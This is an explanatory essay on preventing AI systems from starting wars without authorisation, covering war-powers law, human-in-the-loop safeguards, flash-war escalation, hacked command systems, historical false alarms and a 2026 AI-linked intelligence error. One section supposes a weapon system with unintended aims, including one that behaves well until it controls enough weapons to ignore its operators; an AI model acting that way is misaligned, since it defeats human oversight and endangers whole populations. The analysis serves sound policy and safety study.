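# Preventing AI Systems from Starting a War Without Authorisation: Safeguards, and the Limits of Education and Technical Fixes

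## What it means for an AI system to start a war

Unauthorised initiation occurs when a weapon, a computer system or a military unit starts hostilities without a decision by anyone with legal authority. The problem is older than computers, since a nervous sentry or disobedient general could always start a fight the government did not want. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that imitates aspects of intelligent human behaviour, adds a new way for it to happen. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets, and some weapons can find and attack a target by themselves. An AI system could in principle fire on another country's forces, or attack its computer networks, before any leader knew there was a crisis.

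### Who decides on war, and how the order travels

In most countries the head of state or the government decides whether to go to war, and countries differ in how much approval they require from the legislature. A comparison in the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Parliamentary Library Papers* illustrates the range. Denmark's constitution requires parliament's consent before the country uses force against another state, except in defence against an armed attack on the country or its forces. In Britain the prime minister decides on behalf of the Crown and Parliament has no legal role, although the government asked the House of Commons to vote before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

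The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and the President command of the forces. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 recognises three grounds on which a President may send troops into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States or its forces. Presidents have claimed wider powers than that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the use of military force. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a major military operation against Iran, and the President did not seek authorisation from Congress, according to the Brookings Institution's summary of a session for congressional staff. People can therefore dispute whether a war was properly authorised even when everyone knows who ordered it, and an AI system makes the problem worse because it might start one without any order.

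Under federal law, a US President's order to use force passes to the Secretary of Defense and then to a combatant commander, a four-star officer who leads forces from several services, for instance all those in the Middle East. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, may transmit the order but has no command authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control of the military. The combatant commander then passes the order to the ships, aircraft and units that carry it out. Each person along the way can ask whether the order is genuine and makes sense, but an AI system that opens fire on its own bypasses all of them.

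Machines are most likely to get permission to use force in self-defence without asking first, because an incoming missile leaves little time to ask. Danish and US law both make an exception for self-defence, and military units generally have standing permission to fire back when attacked.

### Three cases

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) opens with a hypothetical from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their shared border in the snow, each side with a tracked robot that carries a machine gun and can identify threats. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires a rifle. The Russian robot detects the gunshots and misclassifies them as an attack.

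What it means for an AI system to start a war depends on what the system is allowed to do. Suppose an armed Russian robot has orders to hold fire until a soldier approves, but a software fault or an intruder in its network makes it shoot anyway. The system has then acted without any human decision. Suppose instead that a commander had set the robot to return fire whenever it came under attack, and it shoots as designed. It has then acted within authority that a person delegated earlier, applying a general rule to a situation that the person never saw. In a third case, the robot cannot fire by itself, but it falsely reports an Estonian attack, the report reaches Moscow, and the leadership orders a strike. Here people decide on war because of false information from the system.

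The malfunction and the delegated response are the core of the subject. Delegation is itself a decision, and the commander who switched on the robot should answer for it, but that does not make a war begun by a robot on standing orders as authorised as any other. The commander chose a rule for answering attacks, and there was no attack. Nobody weighed whether these gunshots, on this day, were worth a war with Estonia and its allies. Moreover, an officer who may lawfully order return fire usually has no power to take the country to war. *Delegating war initiation to machines*, a 2024 article, argues that giving a system the autonomy to initiate force may effectively delegate the decision to start a war, and that whether a country's leader may hand that decision to anyone else is a complicated legal question.

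A government that goes to war on false information is a boundary case, because the people with authority did decide. This has happened without AI. In August 1964, two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. The United States responded with air strikes, and Congress then passed a resolution that opened the way to a much larger war. A rule requiring human approval would not have stopped this, because humans approved every step. The case can therefore be used to test whether a safeguard improves the decision or only ensures that a person signs it.

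### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The US definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which a Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The primer's example is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself after a pilot picks the target and fires. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects incoming missiles by radar and fires on them, while a sailor at a console can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone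 has activated it. A common example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on the radars it detects.

These labels describe attacks on particular targets, and they don't work well for describing who starts a war. A pilot who fires a missile against orders is in the loop, but the resulting war would still be unauthorised. The Phalanx fires without a human approving each burst, but it is unlikely to start a war because it mostly shoots at things that are about to hit the ship. It could still start one by shooting down an airliner. A system that responded by striking the base that launched the missile would have the same label but be far more dangerous. The more important questions are whether the human involved has the authority to decide on war, and how much harm the system can do before that person can act.

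Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states have no shared definition of "human control" or of terms such as "human in the loop". Two governments can therefore both promise "human control" and mean different arrangements.

### Automated self-defence and decision support

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, two scholars of international politics, have tried to shift attention from AI on the battlefield to AI in the decision to go to war. Their paper *Computer says, "war"* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which AI could enter that decision. One is automated self-defence, in which a system detects an apparent attack and responds with force or a cyber operation without waiting for approval. Examples include autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles whose encounters escalate, and automatic replies to cyber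 attacks. The other is the decision-support system, which gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations but does not act itself, so people still make the final decision.

The Russian robot that shoots back is an example of the first route, and the one that reports to Moscow is an example of the second. The two routes are distinct in principle but may be harder to tell apart in a crisis. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders who formally make the decision could end up merely endorsing what the computer produced, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook problems it has not flagged.

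Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that the claim is speculative. Their evidence is better for decision support. They cite reports that a security consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks, and they note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made agreements in late 2024 that brought their models into US defence work. For automated self-defence that starts a war, they rely on scenarios. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because they infer it from the spread of AI in other fields and from states' wish to match their rivals, and governments have sometimes declined to automate things they could have automated.

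Erskine and Miller also set aside the fear that AI will escape human control. They think the danger is that leaders will be tempted to hand over responsibility to systems that only simulate judgement. Others in AI safety take the loss of control more seriously. The definition of unauthorised initiation applies whichever view is right. A system might open fire because of a bug, corrupted data or a hacker, or because training gave it aims its developers never intended. In each case, no authorised person would have decided on the war.

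### Two bodies of law

International law treats whether a state may fight separately from how it fights. The law on starting wars, *jus ad bellum*, rests mainly on the United Nations Charter. *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, an explainer from the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that countries must refrain from the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence, except in self-defence or following a decision of the UN Security Council. The law on conducting wars, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, is meant to limit suffering once fighting has begun. It binds both sides equally, whoever is in the wrong. If its protections depended on who was in the wrong, each side would claim to be the victim of aggression and the rules would protect nobody.

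An AI system could do well under humanitarian law and badly under the law on when states may use force. For example, an armed underwater drone might mistake a passing foreign warship for an attacker and sink it. If no civilians died, the sinking would raise few objections under humanitarian law about the choice of target or civilian harm. But the drone's owner would have used force against a state that had not attacked it. Whether an honest mistake would excuse the owner is unsettled. Making the drone more accurate at hitting warships would not prevent such a mistake.

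Most of the debate about military AI concerns the conduct of war rather than the decision to start one. Erskine and Miller find this focus in the main diplomatic efforts, including the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons and a US-led declaration of 2023 whose legal commitments refer to humanitarian law. They suggest that a weapon that picks its own targets is an obvious thing to regulate, whereas software that advises a cabinet looks harmless and also has civilian uses. They add that deliberations about war are secret, and that governments are reluctant to accept limits on their own power to decide on war. The debate has since widened somewhat. The document from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, which 61 states supported, lists escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

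### Accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised war

Writers on unintended war call it accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised, often loosely. An accidental war begins with an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a shot at the wrong target. An inadvertent war begins when someone acts deliberately without realising that the act crosses a line that matters to the other side. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea believing that China would stay out, but China intervened. This widened an existing war, but the misjudgement was of the same kind. An unauthorised war begins with an act that no one with legal authority had decided on, and a rogue officer can cause one deliberately.

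The categories overlap, and AI makes the overlap worse. A robot that fires because of a fault would cause a war that is both accidental and unauthorised. But two states' systems could also start a war while each behaves exactly as designed. Erskine and Miller mention a scenario in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning. Each government would have intended its own system's rules but not the resulting war, which would be inadvertent and involve no authorised decision. Analysts call such an exchange a flash war if it happens too fast for people to intervene.

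False alarms are hard to classify for a different reason. A leader who launches missiles because a screen wrongly shows an attack acts on purpose but also makes a terrible mistake. Wan, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), argues that the usual division between deliberate and inadvertent nuclear use doesn't fit such cases. Wan instead separates use under declared doctrine, use through escalation, unauthorised use and accidental use, and counts false alarms as accidental use. For AI, it matters more that the leader had authority and used it, so this is another case of a misinformed government.

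A good sceptical reply is that such wars hardly ever happen. In *Wars are not accidents*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) finds few historical examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and US leaders held back from retaliating. In April 2024 Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel, and no full-scale war followed. The United States and Israel chose to begin their major operation against Iran in 2026. This record should lower estimates of the risk, since a machine's first shot does not oblige either government to continue. It is weaker evidence about automated forces, because leaders in these cases had time to hold back, and a system that retaliates in seconds would not give them that time.

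### Why the nuclear case looms so large

Much of this literature is about nuclear weapons, mainly because of the scale of the harm they could cause. Another reason is that the decision to use them can rest with one person. In the United States, only the President has the authority to order nuclear use, so the decision could depend heavily on the information one person receives from an AI-assisted warning system. Governments have also been most willing to make public pledges of human control in this area.

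Still, Erskine and Miller see very little inclination anywhere to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. A war started by an AI system would more plausibly begin below the nuclear level, with a drone, a missile battery or a cyber operation, and could become nuclear later. Wan (2025) describes how fighting on land, at sea or in the air can spill into space and cyberspace, or start from events there, and how mixing nuclear and non-nuclear systems makes it harder to tell what an attacker meant to hit. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) judges that pathways of escalation, including to nuclear use, are growing more numerous and harder to predict. Su and colleagues add that AI-enabled conventional weapons could threaten the command systems on which nuclear forces depend, and that nuclear-armed states have begun to include advanced conventional threats in their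 doctrines.

A pledge limited to the nuclear launch order would not cover these ways of starting a war, and neither would some existing rules for weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, yet Erskine and Miller think a machine could start a war by automatically counter-attacking another country's networks.

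## How a war could begin without a human decision

An AI system could start hostilities through a chance encounter between armed craft, an automatic reply to a cyberattack, a corrupted command system, or aims its operators never gave it. No known war has begun in any of these ways, so the evidence consists of scenarios, wargames and comparisons with other automated systems.

### Uncrewed craft that meet at sea or in the air

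Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol boat, both armed and uncrewed, are shadowing each other near a disputed reef. The Chinese boat cuts across the American boat's bow because of a steering fault. The American boat has standing permission to defend itself, and its software classifies the manoeuvre as a ramming attack and fires. Officials in Beijing see that an American vessel has fired on a Chinese one in waters China claims. They can't tell whether an admiral ordered it, and an American statement blaming the software would sound like an excuse.

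A sailor ashore watching over a video link has perhaps a few seconds to stop the gun. But an enemy can jam the link, and underwater craft often have none because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Without a link, the last person who could have prevented the shot is the commander who chose the settings before the craft left port.

Crews avoid such clashes partly by following shared rules on who gives way and how to signal. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the current rules for sea and air inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to craft without crews. The experts who played its wargame on such encounters concluded that the United States should adopt safety protocols for them even if China refused to. Inadvertent escalation might also start when militaries use increasingly autonomous ships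 for deception, an example given in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to fight. They expect this to make small clashes between well-matched rivals more likely, and any of these could escalate. But a government can also tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a soldier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike.

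### An automatic reply to a cyberattack

Software that monitors a military network detects an intruder and traces the traffic to a server in another country. Most defensive software would only block the traffic, but a system with permission to counter-attack would break into the server and disable it. It could easily hit the wrong country, since attackers commonly work through computers hijacked in other countries. It could also mistake espionage for sabotage, because spies and saboteurs use much the same methods to break in.

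The country that owns the server sees one of its networks fail without warning. If its nuclear forces depend on that network, its leaders may suspect that someone is trying to disarm them. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement". It judges that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war, and that such attacks could escalate the war. An automatic counter-attack might hit one of these targets in peacetime.

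A watch officer could intervene if the system paused between blocking the intruder and striking back. Without a pause, the last human decision is the earlier one to allow automatic counter-attacks. However, breaking into a well-defended network usually takes hours or weeks, so a system could do serious damage within seconds only if someone had already set up access to the other side's network.

### A command system that someone has hacked or misled

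An air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at aircraft that its radar data mark as hostile. An intruder who wanted to start a war between two countries could change those data to mark a neighbour's patrol plane as hostile, and the battery would shoot it down. The neighbour would see that the missile came from a known battery and have little reason to suspect a third party. The battery's owner might not suspect one either, since its own records would show a hostile aircraft. A person could stop the launch by checking the radar data against a source the intruder hasn't reached, such as a second radar or air traffic controllers, but only if the battery has to wait for that check before firing.

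An intruder can also deceive people instead of interfering with weapons. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) says an adversary could use AI to compromise nuclear command systems or to expose decision-makers to disinformation. Experts at workshops held by RAND, a US research organisation, worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants using wrong information (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). Such a strike would follow a misinformed human decision, like the one after the Gulf of Tonkin.

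AI has also made skilled intrusion much easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Military command networks have defenders and often no internet connection, so the result does not show how vulnerable they are.

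### A system with aims nobody gave it

A navy might train a ship-defence system in simulated battles and reward it for keeping its own ships afloat. If nothing in the training penalises starting a battle, the system may learn that shooting first is safest. Then, during a peacetime exercise, a foreign destroyer points its targeting radar at one of the ships, and the system fires.

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares this kind of failure to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, a system designed to win a battle might choose an attack that makes sense there but leads to a war its own country didn't want.

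The destroyer's government would see an attack that looked planned, with a sensible target and good timing, so it would find an apology harder to believe than after an obvious malfunction. The best chance to prevent the attack comes before deployment, when testers can put the system in peacetime situations and see whether it shoots. After deployment, someone would have to notice a worrying pattern and disconnect the system from its weapons.

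A badly chosen reward is an ordinary engineering mistake and doesn't require a very intelligent system. Some AI safety researchers worry about a worse case, in which a system knows its operators would object and behaves well until it controls enough weapons to ignore them. Testing might not reveal this. Such a system would have to be far more capable than a ship's gun controller, and nobody has shown this behaviour in a fielded weapon.

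### Flash wars and the flash crash

The term "flash war" comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 9%, most of it in about five minutes. About $1 trillion in market value disappeared. The exact cause remains uncertain, but according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a large sale of futures contracts set off the crash, and high-frequency trading programs then passed the contracts rapidly back and forth as prices fell. Each program was following a reasonable rule for avoiding losses. Human investors added to the fall by selling too.

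Military writers have a similar fear, that combat could become too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

A simple calculation illustrates how two automated systems could escalate even if each side had designed its system to calm things down. Suppose each system answers an attack with 95% of the force it has received. If both measured accurately, the fight would die out. But suppose each overestimates the incoming force by 20%. Side A fires 100 units of force. Side B measures 120 and answers with 95% of that, which is 114. Side A measures about 137 and answers with 130. Each reply is bigger than the last by a factor of

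g = 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14

Counting each reply as one exchange, the force after n exchanges is

F(n) = F(0) × gⁿ

where F(0) is the force of the first attack. At two seconds an exchange, the force doubles about every 11 seconds and is about 50 times its starting level after a minute. Five minutes contain 150 exchanges, and the formula then gives about 340 million times the original force. No country has that much force, so the model must break down well before then.

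The point at which escalation begins is more informative than the final number. The fight grows if g, the factor by which force changes with each reply, is above 1, and fades if g is below 1. If each side replies with 95% of the force it thinks the other used, any overestimate above about 5% makes the fight grow. Cutting replies to 80% would bring g down to 0.96, so the fight would fade even if both sides overestimated by 20%. Better measurement by one side isn't always enough. With replies at 95%, if side A measured perfectly and side B still overestimated by 20%, the force would grow by about 8% with every pair of replies.

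The model leaves out the time weapons take to travel. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound needs about 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. Five minutes would then allow only three exchanges, and the force would grow by about half. An interval of two seconds is more realistic for electronic jamming, guns at close range, or cyber operations with access planted in advance. Ammunition is also limited. If the first attack were a single missile, each side would have fired about a hundred in under a minute, roughly the number of missile launch cells on an American destroyer.

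The model also treats force as a single quantity, although sinking a ship is a different kind of act from jamming a radar. It assumes that the errors always run in the same direction, but if the systems underestimated as often as they overestimated, the fighting would usually die down. And it leaves out people, who might switch the systems off after the first exchange or, like the investors in 2010, make things worse.

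The stock-market analogy has weaknesses. Trading programs deal in prices under common rules, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no authority can pause both sides of a battle. After the crash, prices recovered most of their losses the same day, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. A battlefield is also less predictable than a market, but most of what happens there is much slower. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is therefore wrong to infer that if a crash could happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could erupt even more rapidly on a battlefield.

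### RAND's wargame

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND explored machine-speed escalation in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their forces and used that choice to signal resolve and commitment.

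The speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. But the fighting escalated until people were killed, which Wong said made it "a different game". The researchers concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. They also thought crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

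This was one exploratory game, and real machines might not behave as its designers assumed. It can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how often it would operate. Whatever the game's limits, using autonomy settings as signals is worrying, because a commander who hands control to machines to look determined also gives up time in which somebody could have stopped the first shot.

People who want more military AI share some of this concern. The Arms Control Association quotes a US commission that urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 but also warned that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation".

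### The case that people will start the war

Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) sets out his argument, which starts with political leaders. They are confident in their own judgement, and would not give up the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine's advice against that judgement. An elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would probably lose office, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

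Singer adds that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding and striking moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions, although a secret project might not appear in them. There is also no data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs. American law and a 2024 understanding between the US and Chinese presidents also support human control.

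The more likely dangers, in this view, come from AI's effects on human decisions. Countries that fear falling permanently behind in AI feel less secure the faster they race. Fake images and faulty analysis can mislead leaders, who may also overrate their own AI or their enemy's. AI-enabled hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, down from between 15 and 30. Satellites that detect the launch could still give earlier warning, so less time may be lost in practice.

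Past wars offer some support for the worry about overconfidence. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor believes that new technology will bring a quick and fairly easy victory. Its examples include Germany's reliance on railways in 1914 and American hopes for precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. A leader with an advantage in AI could make the same mistake, though the resulting war would be authorised.

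Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could cause one by flooding leaders with information faster than they can digest it, even if it never launched a weapon, recommended a strike or intended any harm. Some of that information may be wrong, as when a US military AI system produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship in 2026. Accurate information can also mislead leaders if it arrives without context.

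Slovic and Lin's evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could instead support a nuclear strike on a major city, which would end the war sooner without further American troop deaths. Support was 31.6% among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but 40% supported one of the two. Slovic and Lin attribute these results to "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

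The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so a president with advisers might choose differently. But the experiment suggests how a decision-support system could influence a decision to use force just by selecting which options a leader sees together. All the information it provided could be true, so making it more accurate would not prevent this.

Singer agrees with Slovic and Lin that a person would probably give the order, and that bad information and haste are the main dangers. They disagree about how far to trust that person. Singer thinks leaders won't defer to a machine, partly because they are confident in their own judgement, and recommends controls on hypersonic weapons and more education about AI for political and military leaders. Slovic and Lin consider human judgement the weak point, and want institutional guardrails to protect leaders from their worst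 impulses. If they are right, a leader who understands AI well could still make a terrible choice.

Singer's argument is persuasive for nuclear launch, although Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contend in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But Singer's argument doesn't apply to a patrol boat with permission to return fire or a network that counter-attacks automatically, because delegating those decisions looks like routine self-defence. Singer also expects that opposing military AI systems will probably first clash in a live, high-stakes situation, where "miscalculation is almost certain".

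## Human approval before force is used

Requiring a person to approve each attack is the most widely endorsed safeguard against machines starting wars, and several governments have pledged to keep this requirement for nuclear weapons. The American patrol boat near the disputed reef would not have fired if its software had needed a person's approval first. How well the safeguard works depends on what the person can find out before deciding.

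### What the approving person can see and do

Suppose the boat's software has to send a request to an officer ashore before using force. The officer sees a map with two icons closing on each other, a label reading "hostile: ramming", and buttons to approve or refuse. Nearly everything on the screen comes from the software requesting permission. If it has misclassified a steering fault as an attack, the screen will show the officer an attack.

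The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, is a real display of this kind. It combines data from many sources to help people find targets. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the officer behind it wanted a digital map with a white dot that a user could click to get coordinates and target them. Maven also helps the chain of command approve strikes, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). A dot is quick to understand, but unless the display also gives the age and origin of the data, a dot from this morning's satellite image looks the same as one from a ten-year-old record.

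The officer watching the patrol boat has a few seconds to decide. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, led Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting system. He notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a president may have "mere minutes" under a policy of launch-on-warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land. In other nuclear crises, leaders might have days or weeks.

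An independent check uses information that would still be right if the first system were wrong. The officer could ask the crew of a nearby ship to look at the Chinese boat, or phone the Chinese coast guard. Zooming in on the same video helps less, and reading the software's explanation of its own output may not help at all. Any check takes time, so a deadline of a few seconds leaves no room for most of them.

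If the boat needs approval to fire, a broken radio link or an officer who doesn't answer prevents the attack, but if it fires unless someone stops it, either one lets the attack go ahead. Even a clear refusal may not be final, because the software can request approval again when the boats are closer, or a superior can overrule the officer. The officer also has an incentive to approve, because someone who refuses and loses the boat will have to explain why they ignored a warning, while someone who approves a mistaken attack can at least cite what the screen showed.

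### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado and at other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the President's emergency command plane took off, though the President was not aboard. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Officers found the error within minutes by checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing its warning software.

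The next alarm came on 3 June 1980. Displays at American command posts again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed from one post to another. Bomber crews started their engines. The inconsistent numbers made officers suspicious, and the sensors had again detected nothing. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in a communications device and was putting stray digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

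In the third case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system registered the launch of one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false detections. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Soviet ground radars could not have detected any missiles until several minutes later, and they never did.

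The three errors arose in different places, so different checks could expose them. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked and the fault lay in the computers or communications behind them, so checking the sensors directly was enough to expose it. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and Petrov had no second sensor he could check in time. His argument about the number of missiles was good, but it would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed a full-scale attack. It would also fail against an intruder who knew what a convincing attack looked like.

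The alarms are better evidence for careful human analysis than for final approval by a leader. In each case, lower-ranking officers rejected the warning before a president or general secretary had to decide whether to launch. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five launches. They reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, rather than treating him as a model for others.

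### How much a second check is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the source of a check matters. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and the warning system detects 99% of real attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

When the alarm sounds, it is tempting to think an attack is 99% likely. But 99% is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and the officer needs the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

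P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The reason is easier to see with whole numbers. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. Over the same period it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real.

An added check that lets every real alarm through could use a separate sensor and catch 90% of false alarms. That would leave 1,000 false alarms alongside the 99 real ones, so about 9% of the alarms that pass would be real. If the check instead relied on the same data as the first system and caught only 10% of false alarms, 9,000 would remain and the figure would stay close to 1%.

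| Check after the alarm | Chance that a surviving alarm is real | Average gap between surviving false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 27 years |
| Same data, catches 10% | 1.1% | 30 years |
| Separate sensor, catches 90% | 9% | 270 years |
| Two separate sensors, each catches 90% | 50% | 2,700 years |

Human approval could belong in any row of this table, depending on what the person checks. If an officer looks at the same display and agrees that it shows missiles, the approval belongs in the second row, whatever the officer's rank or training. If the officer phones a radar station, it belongs in the third. So approval makes the system much safer only if the person can independently find out what is happening. Even then, 9% is far too low to justify launching nuclear weapons, and the person should still refuse.

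The last row assumes that the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If one intruder has altered both feeds, or both pass through the same faulty chip, the second sensor adds almost no evidence. In practice, checks also sometimes dismiss a real attack. A country whose submarines could retaliate days later can still respond after that mistake, but a warship with a missile ten seconds away has no time to correct it, which is why navies let the Phalanx gun fire without waiting for human approval.

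The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the daily chance rises to one in 1,000 in a severe crisis, an unchecked alarm would be real about 91% of the time. False alarms would be as frequent as before, since a crisis doesn't make chips fail more often, but a leader would have much better reasons to believe one. General scepticism about surprise attacks therefore gives the least protection during a crisis, when a mistake is most likely to start a war. A separate sensor would still catch 90% of the false alarms.

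### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence, found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

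*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's explanation of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for military intelligence, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary professional analysis. Officials discovered only shortly before the planned boarding that AI had helped produce the report, according to the CNN passage in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

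CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Exactly how the officials caught the error is also unclear (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for independent investigations, but the material they released did not confirm the story (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

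One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and boarding the ship might have led only to a furious protest from Beijing. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until an agreed inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing, and nobody fired a shot. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been riskier. The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

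Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made a similar point to Keating. She said there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its origins. If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI in the ship case made this worse by improving the presentation of a claim that nobody had checked. Officers who passed the report on could have made it seem more authoritative without adding any evidence, like the colonel who looks at the same display.

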